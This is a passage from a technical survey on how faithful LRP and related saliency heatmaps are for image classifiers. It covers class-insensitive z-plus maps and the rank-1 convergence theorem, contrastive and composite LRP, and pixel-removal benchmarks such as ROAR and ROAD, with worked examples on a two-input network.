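The draw reverses both the causal importance of the inputs and the LRP-0 map. The z-plus map keeps its two-to-one ratio, and Guided Backpropagation keeps its equal split. Since the inputs' order of importance differs between the two networks, no single ranking can be right for both. If causal importance really changed, a failed test therefore shows that the map is unfaithful to at least one of the networks, but not which one. Here z-plus is right about the random network and wrong about the original, but in another case it could be the other way round.

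A pass establishes less than a failure, because random scores pass too. It rules out a map that depends only on the image, such as the output of an edge detector, but does not show whether the highlighted pixels affect the class score. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested, including LRP-epsilon and z-plus, changed to some degree, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version. The 2018 results neither refute nor endorse LRP on GoogLeNet. They concern another network, and the closest method they cover, gradient times input, passes or fails depending on whether one looks at the signs.

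## Relevance maps that barely change with the class

The randomisation tests check whether changing the network changes the map. One can also keep the network fixed and change the class. Sixt and colleagues took a photograph of a cat and a dog and made two z-plus maps of it for VGG-16, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". They rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and measured the L1 difference, which is based on the absolute differences between pixel scores. The difference was 0.000371, and the dog is as bright in the "Persian cat" map as in the "King Charles spaniel" map.

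A method is class-insensitive if its map stays nearly the same whichever class it explains. Similar maps can be correct, since the scores for "Persian cat" and "Siamese cat" may depend on the same pixels, and a bare wall should be dark in the map for every class. They are harder to justify for a cat and a dog. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) covered either the labelled object or everything around it with the mean colour. The class's logit fell further when the object was covered, most clearly for small objects. This held for VGG-16 on ImageNet and for CaffeNet on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. These results are averages, but they make it likely that the cat and dog scores each depend mainly on the matching animal.

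The same fault appears in the two-input network once it has a second class. Let the second output be $g = h_1 + h_2$, which is 4 at the input (2, 1). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $g$ by 3 and the first output, $f$, by 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves $g$ unchanged and lowers $f$ by 2. So $x_1$ matters more for $g$, and $x_2$ matters more for $f$. Z-plus divides $g$ into (3, 1). As shares of the total, its maps are (0.67, 0.33) for $f$ and (0.75, 0.25) for $g$. Input $x_1$ gets the larger share in both maps, which is right for $g$ but wrong for $f$.

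### Why z-plus maps converge

Z-plus passes relevance down a layer by multiplying it by a matrix of shares. For the lower layer of the small network, the matrix is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1 \\ 1/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows how $h_1$ divides its relevance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second column does the same for $h_2$. Output $f$ gives all its relevance to $h_1$, while output $g$ gives three quarters to $h_1$ and one quarter to $h_2$. Each map is therefore a weighted average of the two columns, and $x_1$ gets at least two thirds of the relevance in any such average. So $x_2$ cannot rank first in the z-plus map of any class that gives these hidden units non-negative relevance.

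Further layers narrow the range. The two classes' shares differ by 0.25 at the hidden layer and by 0.083 at the inputs. If a deeper network used the same matrix in every layer, each layer would cut the difference to a third of its previous value, and ten more layers would reduce it to about 0.0000014.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be matrices without negative entries that approach a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Then their product approaches a rank-1 matrix, one whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$:

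$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \to c\,\gamma^T$$

The proof follows the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones, which all lie inside the cone that the old columns span. The widest angle therefore cannot grow. Let $v_i$ be the old columns, scaled to length 1, let $a$ and $b$ be two columns of the next matrix, and let $s_n$ be the cosine of the widest angle after $n$ matrices. If $a$ and $b$ produce the widest new angle, then

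$$s_{n+1} \ \ge\ \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j}\ \ge\ s_n$$

The rest of the proof shows that the cosine can stop short of 1 only in the excluded cases.

Multiplying any vector $v$ by a rank-1 matrix gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, which is always the same pattern $c$ times a number. The upper layers, which distinguish the classes, can then change only the size or the sign of the map. With z-plus, each column of shares adds up to 1 if biases take no relevance, so a fully converged map would be

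$$R = f_k(x)\, c$$

where $f_k$ is the score of class $k$. This map conserves relevance perfectly for every class but shows the same picture each time.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) had arrived at the z-plus rule independently in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, and their account offers an intuition for the theorem. They treat a unit's relevance as the probability that a random walk from the output unit visits it, where each step goes to an input with probability equal to its z-plus share. After enough steps, the walk's position depends little on where it started.

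The theorem does not apply to LRP-0, whose matrices contain negative entries. In the small network, LRP-0 gives (0, 2) for $f$ and (4, 0) for $g$, so it ranks the inputs correctly for both classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found almost identical z-plus maps for the three top classes of a photograph, and even for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. They attributed this to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which let relevance through at the same places whatever the class. The small network is evidence against this explanation, because both hidden units are active for both classes and there is no pooling, yet LRP-0 distinguishes the classes and z-plus does not. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation.

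The theorem describes an infinite chain of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. The theorem's conditions also suit dense layers better than convolutions, because convolutional units that cover distant parts of an image share no inputs, which puts their non-negative columns at right angles. Sixt and colleagues expect 1 × 1 convolutions to converge only within each position, and larger overlapping filters to converge across the image, but more slowly than dense layers. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices about the size of VGG-16's, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. The simulation treated every filter as 1 × 1, so it did not measure how fast relevance mixes across an image.

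### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues therefore used 200 validation images to measure convergence on VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers trained on CIFAR-10. One experiment compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods, including z-plus, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Noise can lower the SSIM, as the dispute over randomisation showed, but it cannot easily explain a value near 1 for unrelated classes.

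In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random numbers. They passed two of these vectors down through the layers and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With five random vectors per image, they followed 1,000 paths. Every method they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, in part, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$. On the small network, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged, although it produces negative entries and the theorem does not cover it.

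Maps with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ noticeably. The z-plus maps for $f$ and $g$ are that similar, but their shares differ by 8 percentage points. In convolutional layers, the researchers also computed the similarity separately at each position. A high value there means that the upper layers can no longer change the mixture of channels at a position, but they may still make one position brighter than another. The comparison of classes provides the evidence that whole maps stay the same.

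The exceptions support the explanation. DeepLIFT separates positive and negative relevance but lets each influence the other in every linear layer. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged. The rule with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, which gives negative contributions more weight than usual, converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

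Maps that avoid convergence can still be hard to read. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show LRP-0 maps of a photograph for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on VGG-16, and judge them hardly more class-specific than the z-plus maps. Both LRP-0 maps show dense speckle over the same areas. The individual scores in two such maps can differ a lot, which lowers the SSIM, even though a viewer sees no difference.

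Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. When the correct map is unknown, people can easily blame the network for a strange one. Images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have only one labeled object each, so users rarely compare two classes. Low-level features are also enough for some tasks. Their example is brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain and leaves little conflicting evidence in the image.

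### Subtracting a second map

If two maps share almost everything, subtracting one from the other should leave what is specific to each class. Gu and colleagues define contrastive LRP as

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary z-plus map and $R_{\text{dual}}$ is a map for everything except the class. Both start from the same total relevance. One version of the dual map divides the class's score evenly among the other classes, and the other reverses the sign of the class's weights in the top layer. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed earlier, also reverses these weights, but it subtracts the dual map just below the output and passes only the difference down.

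In the small network, subtracting the other class's map gives (0, 0.17) for $f$ and (0.33, 0) for $g$, so the highest-scoring input is now correct for both. But $x_1$ scores zero for $f$, although removing it halves $f$. A contrastive map shows which pixels favour one class over the others and omits those that support all classes equally. This is useful, but it doesn't measure a pixel's causal importance to the class score.

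On VGG-16, Gu and colleagues' contrastive maps separate the zebras from the elephants in photographs containing both, whereas plain z-plus maps show both animals. They also tested the maps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by replacing a 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest score with the average colours at that position and measuring how far the class's activation fell. On AlexNet, a network much like CaffeNet, it fell by 0.162 with z-plus and by 0.209 with the better contrastive version. On VGG-16 the difference was small, with falls of 0.371 and 0.391. Sensitivity analysis did slightly better than plain z-plus on both networks, with falls of 0.172 on AlexNet and 0.376 on VGG-16. The test covers only the highest point of each map, and most of the images show one main object, so it gives the contrastive maps little opportunity to improve on the plain ones.

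Another of their experiments shows more directly that the small differences between maps contain information. They chose eight units in the first dense layer of VGG-16 that were active for a photograph of a toyshop. The units' plain maps were almost identical, but their contrastive maps highlighted different toys. When they replaced the patch highlighted in one unit's contrastive map, that unit's activation often fell more than the other seven units' did.

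Sixt and colleagues reply that contrast doesn't remove the convergence. Their own difference map for the cat and the dog is, in effect, a contrastive map, and it magnifies a remainder of 0.000371. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative numbers in only one layer, and they argue that a network with more dense layers below that layer would become class-insensitive again. The toyshop experiment shows that the remainder can be informative after passing through all of VGG-16's convolutions, but not how much information has been lost.

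A later method obtains its contrast from the softmax. The derivative of the probability $p_t$ of class $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

so starting from the probability instead of the logit compares the class with each rival, weighted by the rival's probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms the idea but objects to the way its inventors scored it. They measured changes in the class probability, which is the very quantity the contrastive version explains, so its win over the logit version was to be expected.

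### Different rules for different layers

Composite LRP is meant to keep class information from being lost in the top layers. In the version that Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe, the dense layers use LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon with a tiny $\varepsilon$, which keep negative relevance, and the convolutional layers use an alpha-beta rule. The layer nearest the pixels often uses a "flat" rule, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs. With LRP-0 at the top and z-plus below, the small network's maps are (1, 1) for $f$ and (3, 1) for $g$. The map for $f$ no longer ranks the wrong input first, but it only ties it with the right one.

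| Result at x = (2, 1) | Output f | Output g |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when each input becomes zero | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| z-plus | (1.33, 0.67) | (3, 1) |
| LRP-0 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Contrastive LRP, other class subtracted | (0, 0.17) | (0.33, 0) |
| Contrastive LRP, top weights reversed | (0, 0.67) | (3, 1) |
| Composite, LRP-0 above z-plus | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured what share of a map's positive relevance falls inside the target object's bounding box. For CaffeNet, they used about 15,000 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC. With the z-plus rule in every layer, boxes that covered at most a quarter of the image received 16.3% of the relevance on average. Changing only the rule in the dense layers raised this to 30.6%. Using LRP-0 in every layer gave 23.6%, and a uniform map would give 10.0%.

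The gain was much smaller for VGG-16 on ImageNet. The share for small boxes rose from 30.6% to 34.7%, and the share for boxes of all sizes fell slightly, from 69.9% to 69.0%. The best composite on both data sets used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and the flat rule at the input, and reached 39.7% for small boxes on VGG-16. The smaller gain on ImageNet fits the diagnosis of class-insensitivity, because a map that highlights every object does badly mainly on photographs with more than one labelled class. But the two data sets were also tested with different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

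Sixt and colleagues also tested composite LRP. On VGG-16, the relevance no longer converged in the dense layers, but it began to converge in the layers below, as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. The dense layers could make whole regions brighter or darker without changing which details stood out within them. A composite map can therefore show that the network located the dog in the right half of the picture, but it can't reliably show whether the ears or the fur mattered.

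Composite LRP helped less on ResNet-50, where it did not prevent the maps from converging globally. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, after global average pooling, so nearly all the propagation takes place in convolutions. The last convolutions work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few successive 3 × 3 filters reach across most of the image.

### What this implies for GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet also ends in average pooling and one dense layer, but Sixt and colleagues did not test it. Gu and colleagues report that maps from "GoogLeNet" barely changed with the class, but they state in their supplement that the network was Inception v3. Its maps also had bright borders, which they traced to the first two max-pooling layers and suspected were caused by the zeros that convolutions add around an image. They left the network out of their numerical tests.

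Zhang and colleagues tested GoogLeNet itself. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the z-plus map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra, and contrast largely removes that highlight. They also ran a "pointing game" on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, after retraining only the output layer for the new classes. A method scores a hit if the highest point of its map for a class lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The difficult subset contains images with a small target and at least one other class.

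| GoogLeNet, hits in % | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP, rule not named | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| z-plus | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| z-plus with contrast | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Contrast raised the score of z-plus by 11 to 12 points on the difficult images, so GoogLeNet's top layer held class information that the plain z-plus maps did not reveal. The scores do not show that the plain maps were identical for all classes, since a map that always points to the most prominent object would also beat the centre of the image.

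Sensitivity analysis beat LRP in all four columns, the opposite of what Samek and colleagues reported for the same network in 2017. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a map points at the right object, while Samek and colleagues tested whether it finds the pixels whose replacement lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues also blurred both kinds of map, which helps a noisy one. Still, LRP's advantage on GoogLeNet does not extend to telling objects apart.

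But contrast made the maps worse at locating whole objects on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the bright part of each GoogLeNet map and compared it with the box around the main object. The map's box was wrong for 38.7% of the images with plain z-plus and 57.0% with the contrastive version, because the contrastive version tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

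GoogLeNet's similarity to ResNet-50 suggests that its z-plus maps converge substantially, but this is an inference. GoogLeNet also lacks skip connections, which carry relevance down without mixing it. However, the 1 × 1 branches in its Inception modules keep relevance at the same position. Small differences in architecture can matter. *CASE*, a 2025 comparison of several networks, found highly class-specific maps at the last convolution of DenseNet-201 but less consistent results at another layer of the same network.

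On GoogLeNet, composite LRP would at least start from a coarse map that depends on the class. Average pooling and the dense layer are both linear, so the class score is the average of 49 local class scores, one for each position of the final grid, plus a bias. LRP-0 divides the score in exactly this way. Propagation through the nine Inception modules below could still remove the detail. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies LRP to the local scores of ResNet-50 one at a time, which gives the propagation an even more specific starting point. But a local score can also depend on other parts of the image. For the bird class "jacamar", an extreme case, covering the bird raised the rate at which the background was classified as a jacamar from 33.3% to 71.8%.

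### Newer rules for residual networks

Where a skip connection rejoins the weighted layers it bypassed, LRP has to divide the relevance between two paths. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide it in proportion to the absolute size of each path's output. With $h_s$ for the skip connection and $h_m$ for the weighted path, the skip connection receives

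$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

and the weighted path receives the rest. This conserves relevance but, as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample from 2015, a path that lowered the activation gets credit for raising it.

Otsuki and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images by deleting and inserting pixels in order of relevance. They scored each relevance method by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. Their own method scored 54.5%, against 37.1% for Grad-CAM and 1.1% for LRP-epsilon. Much of the lead may come from a final step that rounds the pixels' relevance scores to a few levels. In one variant, this step alone raised the result from 37.6% to 51.0%. Rounding adds no information about the network, and it gives many pixels the same relevance score, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties.

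They tested only maps for the correct class, so their results do not show whether the maps change with the class. Z-plus and the absolute-value split both use only non-negative shares, so the argument for convergence still applies, although relevance that stays on the skip path mixes more slowly. Their best result, 64.4%, came from using LRP-epsilon in the upper blocks and z-plus below. This combination lets negative relevance through in the upper blocks, where the classes separate.

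Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoid dividing by a unit's total, which can be close to zero. They multiply each signed contribution by the relevance above and divide by the number of inputs. For a residual block, they rescale the relevance on each path so that its sum is the same at both ends. In the small network, their rule gives (2, 2) for $f$ and (8, 2) for $g$, so the map changes with the class, but the inputs tie for $f$. They describe the rule as conserving relevance up to a factor, which here is 2 for one class and 2.5 for the other. This condition is weak, because one can rescale any map to the right total unless its scores add up to zero.

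The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule keeps the signs. But $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also keeps them and still converged in practice, so only a comparison of classes on a deep network can show whether this rule converges too. A follow-up, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), derives propagation rules from a reference flow chosen in advance and treats conservation as a constraint on the result. If the reference has no negative entries, relevance again follows a random walk from the output to the pixels, and after many steps its distribution can become nearly independent of the class.

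## Removing pixels without creating unnatural images

Most of the evidence for LRP, from the 2015 test on CaffeNet to tests of the newer rules for ResNet-50, comes from replacing pixels and measuring how far the classifier's output falls. Part of that fall may occur because the altered image is unnatural, and only the part caused by removing information the classifier relied on supports the heatmap.

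A classifier can lose much of its accuracy because removing pixels makes images unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The missing information therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the fall, and the first network's unfamiliarity with such images accounts for most of the other 63.

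This affects some maps more than others because maps differ in how they scatter their high scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random noise as a control to a removal test and concluded that both isolated pixels and lost information contribute to the fall. A speckled map could therefore do better than a compact one without being more accurate.

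### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built a test on this experiment and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network, and use the explanation method to make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each level, train a new network from random weights on the damaged training images.
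4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting, using ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They also tested two controls that did not use the network, a random choice of pixels and a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

| Accuracy in % with 90% of pixels replaced | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
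|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images, for comparison | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random pixels | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

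At this level, removing the pixels that the gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Food-101, networks still reached 83.14% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. The first averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of an image, and the second takes the variance of those gradients.

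The gradient row is a slightly unfair test of sensitivity analysis because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, which puts large negative derivatives at the bottom. With squared scores, which restore the order sensitivity analysis uses, all three basic methods did slightly better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators, but not LRP or gradient times input. Of those tested, integrated gradients is the most similar, because it also multiplies a gradient by the input, measured here relative to a black image. They warn against treating it as representative of similar methods, so ROAR's poor results for the basic methods can't be extended to LRP.

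### The retrained network is a different network

Suppose a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the blue sky, and a faithful map marks the sky. ROAR erases the sky from every picture, a new network trained on these pictures learns to recognise the fuselage instead, and accuracy barely changes. The map then gets a poor score, even though it correctly showed what the original network relied on.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, arguing that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, but that steady accuracy is ambiguous because other pixels may carry the same information. Removing more pixels should eventually destroy all the duplicates and make accuracy drop suddenly. In the aeroplane example, accuracy would drop only once the fuselage was removed too, and the drop would still not show which of the two cues the original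 network had used. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a data set's key features.

Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial example that also shows its drawback. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried the signal that determined the class, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs according to what they call the worst possible ranking, with the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held with retraining until all 12 were gone, and they conclude that only ROAR exposed the bad ranking. However, all 16 inputs also share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model would then have depended on the 12 inputs, so the quick fall in accuracy correctly reflected how it worked. Accuracy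 held after retraining because the new models found another solution.

### The class is visible in the holes

Retraining creates a further problem because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out. But the blank area is where the object was, so the new network can still use its position to classify the image correctly.

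They analyse the leak with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the class once the mask is known, and ROAR is meant to measure only this term. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term cancels the second if the altered image hides the mask, but filling the removed pixels with a constant grey makes the mask easy to see.

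In the left-or-right task with both sides equally likely, the remaining pixels add no information beyond the mask, so the first term is 0. The mask determines the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. The third term is 0 because the mask is visible in the image. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the map selected exactly the right pixels to remove.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on real images by training a ResNet-18 on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Leakage may also explain why several methods did worse than random removal in ROAR, since random masks contain no information about the class. Nobody has shown this for the ImageNet results, where the classes and masks are far more varied.

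Their remedy, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the holes less conspicuously. It treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When missing pixels are next to each other, their values depend on each other, so the program solves for them together. It then adds a little noise so a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging.

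Rong and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. With a constant filling, the two orders gave uncorrelated rankings of the methods (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without it). The new filling raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. It also raised the correlation between the rankings from retrained and original networks, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time to about 1% and let them test the original network again.

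However, agreement between tests does not prove that they are right. Filling removed pixels from their neighbours restores whatever can be predicted from them. Plain blue sky therefore looks much the same after removal, and a map gets little credit for marking it even if the classifier depends on it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in both ROAR and ROAD that is linked to how blurred a map is. The eight methods in ROAD's first tests were all versions of integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so those results do not cover LRP either.

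### First in one order, last in the other

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested LRP indirectly in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small convolutional network without biases on CIFAR-10, so LRP-epsilon with a negligible $\varepsilon$ gives the same maps as gradient times input. They compared these maps with those from sensitivity analysis, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT) and a Sobel edge detector by computing AOPC on all 10,000 test images, replacing up to 100 single pixels in each.

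When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean colour, gradient times input ranked first, and deep Taylor decomposition tied with sensitivity analysis. With random colours as the replacement, DeepSHAP ranked first and sensitivity analysis beat deep Taylor decomposition. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a good map should keep the output high. On this test, gradient times input ranked last and the edge detector, which does not use the network, ranked first.

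The reversal has two likely causes. Edge-like maps give low scores to flat areas of colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little information. In signed maps, the lowest scores are strongly negative, so the test starts with pixels that supposedly count against the class instead of those that do not matter. Removing such pixels should raise the probability, but it had little room to rise on the 59% of images where the network was already more than 99% confident. On images with a confidence of 80% or less, the signed maps beat random order again.

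Images with a larger fall in one order also tended to have a larger fall in the other, with a correlation of 0.53 for gradient times input. A good map should produce a large fall in one order and a small one in the other. The positive correlation suggests that some images are easier to disturb, whichever map is used.

Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether the methods ranked in the same order on each image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it varies at random. Values below 0.65 commonly count as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and that was raised by the edge detector, which ranked consistently. Without the edge detector, alpha was at most 0.13 for AOPC when pixels were replaced with random colours, most relevant first, as in the CaffeNet experiment. A method can therefore lead clearly on average even though the average is a poor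 guide to which map to trust for the next photograph.

The researchers also correlated each pixel's score with the fall in the output when that pixel alone changed, which is the most literal measure of its causal importance. The average correlation was close to zero for every method. This may be due as much to the test as to the maps, since changing one pixel can hardly move a probability that is already near 1. The study covers a single small network, and the researchers present it as proof that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

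### Patches from other photographs, and invented ones

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five replacements on two ResNet-50 networks and a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and computes for each image how much each patch should draw on the others. The simplest replacement was the mean colour. The most elaborate was a diffusion model, an image generator that invents a plausible continuation of the surroundings. Their opening example ranks three methods, best first:

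| Replacement | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis |

Blücher and colleagues use the table to show how unstable such rankings are. Integrated gradients moves between first and last place, but LRP ranks above sensitivity analysis all four times. The 2017 conclusion therefore holds when the replacement and order change in these ways, at least in this example.

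Realistic replacements may not remove the cause of integrated gradients' behaviour. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With integrated gradients, the output fell fastest at first, then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, small changes that mislead a network without removing much evidence, and notes that LRP and occlusion did not encounter them.

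To measure how well a network tolerates replaced pixels, Blücher and colleagues remove random regions of an image and average the probability of the original class over the whole process. The type of replacement affected this average most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions and 0.037 for their shape. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but the one with more elaborate training still recognised images largely covered in the mean colour, so whether an altered image is too unnatural to classify can also depend on how the network was trained.

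Their solution combines the two removal orders. Let $B$ be the average output when regions go in random order, $M$ the average when the most relevant go first, and $L$ the average when the least relevant go first. A good map keeps $L$ above $B$ and $M$ below it, and the sum of the two gains is

$$(L - B) + (B - M) = L - M$$

The random baseline, which reflects how disruptive the replacement is in general, cancels out in this difference. Blücher and colleagues call the difference the symmetric relevance gain and report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of replacement, region and network.

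The measure cannot resolve every disagreement. In the two-input network, replacing the inputs with their averages instead of zeros reversed the AOPC ranking of LRP-0 and z-plus, and it reverses their ranking under this measure too. With zeros, the gain is 0.33 for LRP-0 and −0.33 for z-plus. With averages, it is −0.33 for LRP-0 and 0.33 for z-plus. The new replacement changes which input matters, so no way of combining the orders can remove the disagreement.

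### Where LRP stands in removal tests of 2025 and 2026

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested certified maps, which mark pixels whose importance provably withstands small changes to the image. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the first step of deleting top-ranked pixels lowered the network's confidence in the class most for the LRP and RISE maps and least for the Grad-CAM maps. LRP did about as well as RISE, even though RISE builds its maps much as the test works, by covering random parts of the image and recording the output.

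LRP's results on newer architectures are weaker. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches of ImageNet pictures from a vision transformer's input, one by one, and computed the difference between the two removal orders. LRP scored 0.340, better than attention rollout (0.269), which multiplies the network's attention weights through the layers, but worse than AGCAM (0.369) and BiCAM (0.382). On VMamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism, *MambaLIFT* beat MambaLRP, an adaptation of LRP, on 1,000 images. In both cases, the best-scoring method was the one the paper proposed. Blücher and colleagues observe that researchers commonly use removal tests in this way, with a single choice of replacement and order.

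Broader benchmarks have had trouble including LRP. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks. It tested AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention, only on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, because AttnLRP's software has no rules for the other attention mechanisms. *HiLRP* (2026) likewise reports that classic LRP does not run on any of the modern networks it tested.

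Both studies also found that faithfulness correlation, a popular removal measure, barely distinguishes between the methods. It works much like the Sensitivity-n experiment on Inception v3. Nishankar and colleagues removed 20 random sets of 224 values per image, each less than 0.5% of a 224 × 224 picture. Changes that small may hardly affect the output, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. *HiLRP* replaces the measure with two others. One is conservation, which a heatmap would satisfy even if it divided the relevance equally among all pixels.

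### Criteria that cannot all be satisfied

Better replacements for the removed pixels would not end the disagreement, because the tests measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's output falls when the marked inputs are removed, and a large fall is better. Sufficiency measures the fall when only the marked inputs are kept, so a small fall is better. Infidelity tests whether the scores predict the size of the change in output under many different perturbations.

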